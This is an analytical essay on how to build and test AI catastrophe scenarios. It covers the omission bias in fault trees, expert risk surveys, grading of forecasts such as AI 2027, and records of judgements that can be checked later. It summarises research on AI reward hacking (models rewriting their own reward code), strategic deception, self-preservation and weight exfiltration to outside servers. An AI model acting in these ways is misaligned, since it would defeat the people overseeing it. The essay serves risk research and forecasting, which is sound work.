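The right-hand column gives the reasons for changing the elements, but not for leaving out the failure modes. To leave one out, the author has to show that the failure cannot happen, name another scenario that illustrates it, or say who else is dealing with it. "The reviewers found it unlikely" isn't enough, because they judged only one way the failure could happen. If the author has no better reason, the failure mode goes back into the scenario or onto a list of gaps that the organiser publishes with the scenario.

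The new readers may also find something that was not on the original list. For example, they might notice that the hospitals in the revised story could switch services only because somebody had paid for a spare one. The author should add these findings to the list and check whether they were already in the original version.

### Why experts don't notice what is missing

Skipping the original list and asking the experts at the end what the scenarios leave out would be quicker, but there is evidence against doing so. The best known is *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978), which studied how people judge the reasons a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same researchers, describes the experiment again.

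They asked three groups of college students to think of 100 trips that were delayed by at least a minute because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays had each cause. One group saw a diagram with six named causes (the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh category, "all other problems". The other two groups saw pruned diagrams. One lacked the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, while the other lacked the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems. Both kept "all other problems".

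Students who saw the full diagram put 7.8 delays in 100 under "all other problems", and 39 under starting, ignition and mischief together. If the students whose diagram lacked these three causes had remembered them, they would have put 46.8 delays under "all other problems". In fact their figure was only about twice the original 7.8:

| Delays per 100 | Full diagram | Pruned diagram, if students had allowed for the missing causes | Pruned diagram, actual answers |
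|---|---|---|---|
| Starting, ignition and mischief | 39 | Not shown | Not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 46.8 | About 15 |
| Battery, fuel and other engine problems | 53.2 | 53.2 | About 85 |

About 30 delays had moved to the three causes still in the diagram. The students had a category for everything else and were explicitly reminded that the named causes probably did not cover all the possibilities, but this hardly helped.

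A second study found the same effect, and also found that people who saw a pruned diagram thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. If this carries over to AI, an organiser who removes some routes to a catastrophe from consideration may lower readers' estimate of the total risk, even though the actual risk hasn't changed.

Fischhoff and colleagues then repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing causes as the students. In another variation, people considered a cause more important when the diagram divided it into two, an early example of the unpacking effect.

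Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why this happens. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may put a missing cause under one that is still shown, for example by counting a broken starter as a battery problem. Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. The results suggested that failing to think of causes was a broad problem, and unclear categories sometimes made it worse.

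Trusting the diagram would be a fairly sensible reason for a low answer, because someone who reads a list by well-known experts has grounds to think they left out only minor things. But that would not make the answers more useful to an organiser who has just removed something major and wants to know whether anybody notices.

Studies also disagree somewhat about how much expertise helps. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, which is more encouraging than the result for the mechanics. But even the more knowledgeable people did not adjust fully for the missing causes. Experts on AI catastrophes may be in a worse position than mechanics, who have seen hundreds of cars that would not start.

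An organiser can easily repeat the experiment. Half the panel divides 100 points among the failure modes on the original list and "something else". The other half does the same with the failure modes left after the revision. If the first half gave the removed failure modes 30 points, the second half should give "something else" about 30 points more than the first half did. If the difference is only five points, the panel has largely forgotten what the author removed. With a small panel, the result would be only weak evidence.

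### A residual category in practice

In August 2020, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance answered an online survey with a residual category of this kind. It is mainly of historical interest now, because they were judging scenarios that people had written before most of today's AI systems existed. The survey told them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and asked for the probability of five scenarios and of "other scenarios". These were the average answers:

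| Scenario | Average probability |
|---|---|
| One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world | 16% |
| Many AI systems learn to seek influence and later fail catastrophically | 16% |
| AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence over the future | 18% |
| War made worse by AI, or deliberate misuse of AI | 26% for the two together |
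| Other scenarios | 25% |

"Other scenarios" also had the highest median, 20%, compared with 10 to 12.5% for each of the named scenarios. These researchers did not think the list was complete. However, nobody gave a similar group a longer list, so there is no way to tell whether 25% was too high or, as the experiment with cars would suggest, too low.

The categories also overlapped. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, and at least a few called theirs a variation on one of the first three in the table. Part of the 25% therefore belonged to scenarios already on the list. But most of the scenarios they described had no public write-up at the time, so a reader of the literature could not have found them.

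If each expert in the survey could strike out the scenarios they considered improbable, very little of the set would be left, even though the group as a whole spread its probability almost evenly. Among respondents, 89% gave at least two scenarios a probability of 10% or less, and 64% gave at least three a probability that low. Yet every scenario was given 70% or more by at least one respondent.

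A residual category is much more useful if experts have to describe what they put in it. The organiser can then separate new scenarios from variations on listed ones, add the new scenarios to the list, and ask again. Points that nobody can describe should stay under "other", since an expert can have good reason to think the list is incomplete without knowing what is missing.

### What a cut-off would remove

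Organisers sometimes want a simpler rule, such as dropping everything the panel rates below 0.50. In their 2022 survey, Kilian and colleagues published the average impact and likelihood of 46 conditions. They made no such cut themselves, but anyone can use these averages to calculate what this limit or others would do.

Fifteen of the conditions have an average impact of 0.70 or more. Five of these have a likelihood below 0.50: a fast transition to superintelligence, the arrival of high-level AI within 20 years, control of it by a single laboratory or government program, and two conditions about governance, "weak" and "decrease". The number depends heavily on the limit:

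| Remove conditions with a likelihood below | High-impact conditions removed | Other conditions removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2 of 15 | 6 of 31 |
| 0.50 | 5 of 15 | 13 of 31 |
| 0.55 | 8 of 15 | 16 of 31 |

The 0.50 cut-off removes a smaller share of the dangerous conditions (a third) than of the rest (about two-fifths). But it ignores impact, so it removes the fast transition, which has the highest impact in the survey, along with international cooperation, which has one of the lowest.

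Only one of the three arrival periods is above 0.50, so the cut-off would also mean that every remaining scenario has high-level AI arriving in 20 to 40 years. A failure mode that depends on governments having little time to prepare would be much harder to illustrate. In one of the governance dimensions, the conditions "weak", "moderate" and "strong" have likelihoods of 0.44, 0.49 and 0.43, so the cut-off would remove all three and leave no condition for that part of a scenario.

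These ratings are rankings, not probabilities, so the calculation does not show what respondents would have cut. But the last problem would be at least as common with probabilities. If experts divide 100% among three possibilities, at most one can have more than 50%, and often none will. An organiser who needs a cut-off should apply it only after setting aside the high-impact conditions, and should leave at least two possibilities in each dimension.

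A set of scenarios can also lose failure modes without anyone calling them improbable. Stix and colleagues began with 130 works and found 40 scenarios about losing control of AI. They wanted to compare the scenarios on a graph, so they kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction. They acknowledge that this filter may favor extinction, because its economic damage is unusually easy to calculate. They left out human disempowerment because of its "uncertain nature".

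Using only the 12 scenarios that passed was reasonable for drawing a graph, but none of them shows people gradually giving up their influence, so a planner who treated them as a full list of ways to lose control would miss that one. Before reusing such a selection, the planner should look for failure modes that appear in the 28 scenarios that did not pass but not in the 12 that did.

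## Checking judgements against evidence and later events

We can only partly check experts' judgements about the elements of a catastrophe scenario, because we can't wait for the catastrophe to test them. Experiments can show whether AI systems already do what an element describes, and later events can show whether something happened by the date the scenario gave. Experts who disagree can also say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

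### What published experiments can support

An element such as "the agent copies its weights to rented servers" assumes that an AI system has a certain ability. Uuk and colleagues collected 19 studies of eight properties that recur in arguments about losing control of AI:

- agency, or planning and acting without help
- autonomous replication
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system does well in training but has learned the wrong goal
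- persuasion
- reward hacking, or exploiting a badly specified reward
- self-preservation
- situational awareness, or a system's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, including whether someone is testing it
- strategic deception

Three of the researchers separately rated each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity concerns whether a test measures the property and not something else, such as memorised answers. Content validity concerns whether it covers all the important aspects of the property, and external validity whether the result would hold outside the experiment. The possible scores were "reasonable", "proceed with caution" and "insufficient". A fixed rule then turned the three scores into a label:

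| Scores for a study | Result supports the property | Result counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| At least two "reasonable", none "insufficient" | Highly plausible | Highly implausible |
| Mostly "caution", none "insufficient" | Weakly plausible | Weakly implausible |
| Any "insufficient" | Speculative | Speculative |

In one of the studies, Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at. In less than 1% of trials, some models then rewrote the code that calculated their own reward, although nobody had trained them to do that. Further training against cheating did not eliminate the behaviour. However, ordinary training may never include such a series of tasks. The raters gave the study "caution" on all three counts, which makes it "weakly plausible" evidence of reward hacking.

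When Uuk and colleagues combined the studies of each property, they rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible". They rated autonomous replication "speculative" because its two studies conflict, and situational awareness "weakly implausible". Readers can't tell from these labels how much evidence there is. Goal misgeneralisation rests on a single study and strategic deception on seven, yet they have the same label. Their labels differ only under stricter scoring, which lowers goal misgeneralisation to "speculative" and leaves strategic deception unchanged.

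Situational awareness is the only property whose result can change between plausible and implausible depending on how a rater scores the studies. Three studies supported it and three counted against it. The highest-scoring study overall, by Phuong and colleagues, found that models failed its tests. The three supporting studies could not rule out that the models had recognised public test questions from their training data. A stricter rater would call the property "highly implausible", and a more generous one "weakly plausible". If an author deleted the element "the system behaves well because it knows that it is being tested" from a scenario because of this result, they would be relying on a scoring decision that reasonable people could make differently.

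All three raters agreed on 60% of the 75 scores, and two of the three agreed on almost all the others. But 79% of the individual ratings were "caution", so they would often have agreed by chance. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a common measure gives 0.24, and one designed for such lopsided ratings gives 0.67. The raters could also see lists of possible problems from AI models, so they were not completely independent. Their general verdict that the evidence deserves caution seems safe, but their finer distinctions seem less reliable.

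### Why weak evidence is a poor reason to cut

Uuk and colleagues published their assessment in October 2026, but it covers only systems available up to mid-2025. Some delay is unavoidable because researchers must run and publish experiments before anyone can rate them. The delay matters more for negative results than for positive ones. If a 2025 system could deceive its testers, later systems probably can too, but if it failed, a system two years newer may still succeed.

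Some tests are also too dangerous to make fully realistic. The most convincing test of whether a model can survive on the open internet would be to let it try, which no responsible researcher should do. None of the 19 studies scored "reasonable" for external validity, and Uuk and colleagues think a high score may be impossible to reach responsibly for the most dangerous properties. An organiser who kept only elements with strong, realistic evidence would therefore tend to remove the ones that are too dangerous to test.

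The selection of studies should have had the opposite effect, because the researchers gave priority to influential work, and dramatic positive results attract more attention than failures. Even so, the evidence supported a rating of only "weakly plausible".

All eight properties belong to AI systems, so the rubric can help an organiser judge the copying in the 2029 story but not the manager's silence or the ministers' refusal to order a shutdown. For those, the organiser would need accident inquiries or studies of how organisations handle warnings. Uuk and colleagues also leave out cases in which people gradually hand decisions to AI. They don't combine the eight labels into a judgement of how likely loss of control is, because nobody has a tested model of how the properties interact.

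An organiser can still apply the three questions to a single element. If an expert cites an experiment for or against the freelance work in the 2029 story, the panel can ask whether the experiment measured money earned, which parts of the job it left out, and how much help people gave the system.

### Dated statements from 2017

The booklet for the 2017 workshop in Arizona is now old enough to compare with events. Some of its statements have dates:

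| Statement in the booklet | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone will probably be able to produce a four-paragraph email that reads as if a close friend wrote it | 2030 | Happened early |
| Synthetic audio and video will be completely indistinguishable from the real thing | None | Cannot be shown to be wrong |
| Autonomous cyber weapons will start to appear | Within 15 years, so by early 2032 | Not yet due |
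| AI advisers will far surpass doctors at choosing treatments, and the law will guarantee them access to data | 2030 | Not yet due |
| AI systems will govern how people live in much of the world | 2050 | Not yet due |

The statement about the email was right, and if anything too cautious, because anyone can now give a chatbot a few of a friend's old messages and ask for a new one in the same style. Arizona State University called indistinguishable audio and video "inevitable" but gave no date, so the prediction could be confirmed but not refuted. It also didn't specify who must be fooled, and a recording that deceives a worried parent on the telephone may not deceive a laboratory.

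The statement about doctors will be hard to grade even in 2030, because it combines a technical claim with a legal one. AI systems could easily become better than doctors at choosing treatments while the law still lets a doctor refuse to share data. Anyone grading the statement as a whole would then have to call it half right, which wouldn't show which claim was correct.

The booklet also described how the internet could, in extreme cases, become useless for mass communication if fake media and personalised messages were combined with malicious software that adapts and automated searches for security flaws. The contributors were right about a capability, but the worst consequence they imagined has not happened so far. Crime has grown, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) cites FBI figures for losses from cyber-enabled crime, which rose from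 $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. These figures include crimes that didn't involve AI, so they don't measure how much of the rise AI caused.

The booklet doesn't record how probable the participants thought each statement was, or who doubted it. We can therefore check against later events which statements came true, but not whether anyone on the red or blue teams judged them well.

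The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament did record probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the results on three tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The models did much better than most participants had expected. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that occurred:

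| Test | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

All three results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to three separate ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate across all 38 questions, on AI and other subjects, that had been settled by mid-2025. A good general forecasting record therefore did not prevent forecasters from being surprised by AI.

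### The 2022 survey and the forecasts of November 2026

In 2022, Kilian and colleagues asked respondents when high-level AI would arrive, by which they meant agents able to do a substantial share of cognitive tasks. Respondents ranked arrival within 20 years last of the three periods, only just behind arrival after more than 40 years.

Four years later, some forecasters consider an even earlier date likely. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) give the AI Futures Project's forecasts of 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all think that in 2027 a company will probably have AI researchers so good that it would rather dismiss its human researchers than stop using the AI ones. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

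These milestones are more demanding than the one in the survey. If either arrives on time, high-level AI will have come more than a decade before the survey's earliest period ends. Someone could argue that the systems of 2026 already do a substantial share of cognitive tasks, and the survey's wording gives no way to settle the argument.

But a newer forecast is not an event, and this one has changed a lot. The AI Futures Project pushed its expected dates later during 2025. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that fully automates coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed. Less than three months later, the forecast shifted sharply to 2027.

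The main reason for the shift was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR thought that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a factor that high in November at less than 4%. Well-calibrated forecasters sometimes see events they thought that unlikely, so this could have been bad luck, but they decided that something in the model was probably wrong and started looking for the fault. The evidence is still an estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

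Other experts expect later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of the institute's standing panel. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and gave 2050 as the likely year if that happens. The panel answered about half a year before METR's estimate, and it was forecasting its own future opinion as well as the technology.

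It is therefore still unclear whether the 2022 respondents ranked the periods badly, but later events show why a low score was a poor reason to drop a period. An organiser who had removed early arrival from a set of scenarios in 2022 would now have nothing prepared for the dates that the AI Futures Project considers likely.

### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to check because it contains many dated numbers. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, compares the part of the scenario set in 2025 with what happened:

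| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Annualised revenue of the leading company reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion at OpenAI |
| The leading company's value reaches $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this value by October |
| The leading American company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Zero to two months |
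| AI personal assistants struggle to find widespread use | Correct |

The project estimates that events covered by the numerical predictions moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and judges that most of the descriptive predictions were on pace.

The 65% depends on how the graders combined the predictions. They averaged within categories first, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which mostly kept up with the scenario. The project preferred to average by category because it considers computing power less informative than what AI systems can do. That reason is sensible, but anyone planning such a comparison should choose the weights before seeing the results, because they may otherwise choose weights that produce the total they want.

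Two other choices had a similar effect. METR measures how long a software task can be, in human expert time, before an AI system fails too often. On this measure, progress was at 104% of the predicted pace according to the project's model, but only 66% according to its published graph, which contained an error. After a study by METR, the project also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research in early 2025, which was the starting point for another measure (AI Futures Project, 2026). This made reality seem further behind the scenario, even though AI had become more useful during the year, so the grade was arguably too harsh.

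The descriptive predictions are harder to count. Some were already true when the scenario came out, such as the prediction that companies write down principles for their models' behaviour, which the project admits was an easy one. *AI 2027* also predicted that 2025 would have no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. Then the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Users had only partly provoked this, and the project doesn't decide whether it counts.

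The AI Futures Project graded its own work, but it published its numerical predictions and results in a spreadsheet, so others can repeat the calculation. The grades cover only 2025, which is a greater limitation because China's theft of an American model and the two endings come later in the story. Getting revenue right suggests that the writers understood the industry, but it is very weak evidence about whether people would lose control of a superhuman AI.

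A grade can also go out of date quickly. In February, the project calculated that a continued pace of 65% would put the scenario's leap from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029, or about a year later if computing power and staff grew more slowly. By November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The two results concern different measures, so both may be right, but quoting only one will mislead readers.

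### Counting the misses as well

Quoting only the parts of a scenario that came true makes it look more accurate than it was. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, avoids this by grading every prediction it makes. Of its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial successes count as half.

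Even a complete count doesn't show whether the forecasters were good without a record of the probabilities they gave. Getting 48% right would be a poor result if they had given each forecast a 90% chance, but if they had chosen bold predictions and given each a 30% chance, it would mean they had been too timid.

Allowing verdicts other than right and wrong also helps. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the essay's main predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would become less important. For each verdict, the scorecard states in advance what evidence would reverse it, so the grader can't easily change the criteria later.

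Complete records also make it harder to claim that experts always err in the same direction. In the 2022 tournament, they underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses another survey, which asked people to forecast AI developments in 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the actual figure was 81%. But the combined revenue of the leading AI companies was about twice what they expected. An organiser who corrected every judgement upward would have made the revenue forecast more accurate and the SWE-bench forecast less accurate.

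### When an element has not happened

Suppose one expert gave an element a 20% chance of happening by 2030 and another gave it 2%. If it doesn't happen by then, the evidence favours the second expert by a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1, because both experts thought this the more likely result, with probabilities of 80% and 98%. If it does happen, the evidence favours the first expert by 10 to 1.

A larger number of elements makes a better test. Suppose both experts gave the same two ratings to ten independent elements and none of them happened. The probabilities of this result are

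- for the first expert: 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%
- for the sceptic: 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

The ratio is now more than 7 to 1 in the sceptic's favour. But elements of the same scenario are rarely independent, so the actual evidence would be weaker than that.

Many elements also depend on earlier ones. An expert who gave the manager's silence a 30% chance assumed that weights had leaked and an engineer had noticed. If no weights leak before 2030, her judgement hasn't been tested and should be recorded as "condition not met". A warning may also prevent what it describes. If a company reads the 2029 story and sends every alert about leaking weights straight to its board, the manager has no chance to keep quiet, but the original judgement may still have been right.

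An event can also resemble the one forecast without meeting its definition. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The company had already released them, so the suspension did not count.

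The institute was right to apply its own rule. But for scenario writers, the near miss is important evidence that a government will intervene quickly, and a record that allows only "yes" or "no" would leave it out.

### Agreeing on what would change minds

Experts who disagree about an outcome in 2100 may make more progress if they look for something they could observe by 2030 that would bring their views closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, and described the result in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Researchers call such a project an adversarial collaboration.

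Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were specialists worried about AI, whom the project found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years:

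| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The debate caused little of even this small change in estimates. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The groups differed in ways that no single fact about AI would settle. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

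The participants also looked for short-term questions whose answers would narrow the gap. One of the best was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 that AI systems had certain dangerous abilities, including the ability to avoid being switched off. Learning the answer would shrink the expected gap for the median pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points, or by roughly 5%.

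A small invented calculation shows what such a question needs. A worried expert puts the total risk at 20%. She gives the finding a 50% chance, and would move to 30% if it came and 10% if it didn't. A sceptic puts the risk at 0.2% and gives the finding a 10% chance. He would move to 1.1% or 0.1%. The gap between them is 19.8 points now, 28.9 if the finding comes and 9.9 if it doesn't. An observer who trusts both equally would give the finding a 30% chance, so the expected gap is

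30% × 28.9 + 70% × 9.9 = 15.6 points

This is about a fifth smaller than the present gap. The expected gap shrinks only because the two experts expect different answers. If both had thought the finding 30% likely, with the same overall estimates, the expected gap would have stayed at 19.8. A good question is therefore one that the two sides expect to be answered differently, and whose answer would lead at least one of them to change their estimate. The calculation also shows that an answer can widen the gap.

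Participants in both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. The institute thinks this is mainly because a trusted colleague's change of mind suggests that there is new information. But this signpost is not very useful for a scenario panel, because if all the members wait for each other, none of them will change their minds.

The groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years, which covered extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The median sceptic gave such outcomes a 30% chance and the median worried participant 40%. Much of the dispute seems to be about when the harm would come and how bad it would be. If a panel member calls an element implausible, the organiser should ask whether she would still say so if it happened a hundred years later, or if the scenario ended in a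 less complete disaster.

The 22 participants were chosen because they disagreed, so their medians don't represent experts in general. Most of the short-term questions won't have answers until 2030.

### Newer results from the expert panel

The institute's standing panel gives a more recent view of what might move experts. In May and June 2026, it estimated the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than 10% of all people die within five years. The panel answered for two possible worlds. In one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the other, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

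| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The speed of progress is easier to observe than most of the things people disagree about, and in these figures the risk by 2100 varies fivefold depending on it. An element that a panel rated in 2024 assuming slow progress may therefore deserve a new rating now, even if nobody has learned anything about the element itself. Experts still disagreed when they assumed the same speed of progress. Some thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to protect people before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

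The panel answers some questions more than once, so the institute can also measure how much the same people change their estimates. In 2025 and again in April and May 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters estimated how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that compares it with inventions such as electricity and agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants changed their estimate by no more than one point.

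AI itself advanced faster. The same survey asked about METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, this time at an 80% success rate. The best system could complete 1.5-hour tasks when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before the survey closed. More than four-fifths of the growth the experts expected by December had occurred by 8 May.

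### Writing a judgement down so that someone can check it

A panel's note that an element is "unlikely" can never turn out to be wrong. To be checkable, the record needs a dated statement, a probability, a reason and an observation that would change the probability. For the copying in the 2029 story, an expert might write:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | Before 1 January 2032, a company or government confirms that a copy of an AI model ran for at least a week on outside servers without any person having arranged it |
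| Probability | 20% |
| Reason | Models can do most of the separate steps, but companies watch outgoing traffic and would probably stop a large transfer |
| Observation | Before 2029, an independent evaluator reports that a model completed every step in a sealed copy of a real company's network |
| New probability | 44% if this happens, 12% if it does not |

The last line makes it possible to check the expert's reasoning immediately. If she gives the evaluator's report a 25% chance, her two new probabilities must average out to the present one:

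25% × 44% + 75% × 12% = 20%

People readily say what would make them more worried but forget to say what would make them less worried. An expert who would raise her estimate from 20% to 44% if the report appeared, but keep it at 20% if it didn't, has made a mistake. Since she thought the report might appear, its absence should lower her estimate a little.

The wording of a statement also needs testing. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was unsure what was meant by the condition that AI systems could avoid being switched off "in the wild". It could mean that a system keeps copies with several cloud providers, so that another copy takes over when one stops, or that it breaks into secured private computing clusters, which is far harder. The organiser can find such ambiguities by giving two people outside the panel the statement and a few invented news reports, and asking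 whether each report would make the statement true.

The record should also name the person who will decide the result and the date they will check it. If the expert changes her mind before then, she should add a new line and keep the old one, so that others can see how she first judged the element.

The record also needs entries for elements that the author cut. If it covers only the final scenario, readers can use it to check whether those elements failed to happen, but not whether any of the deleted ones came true.
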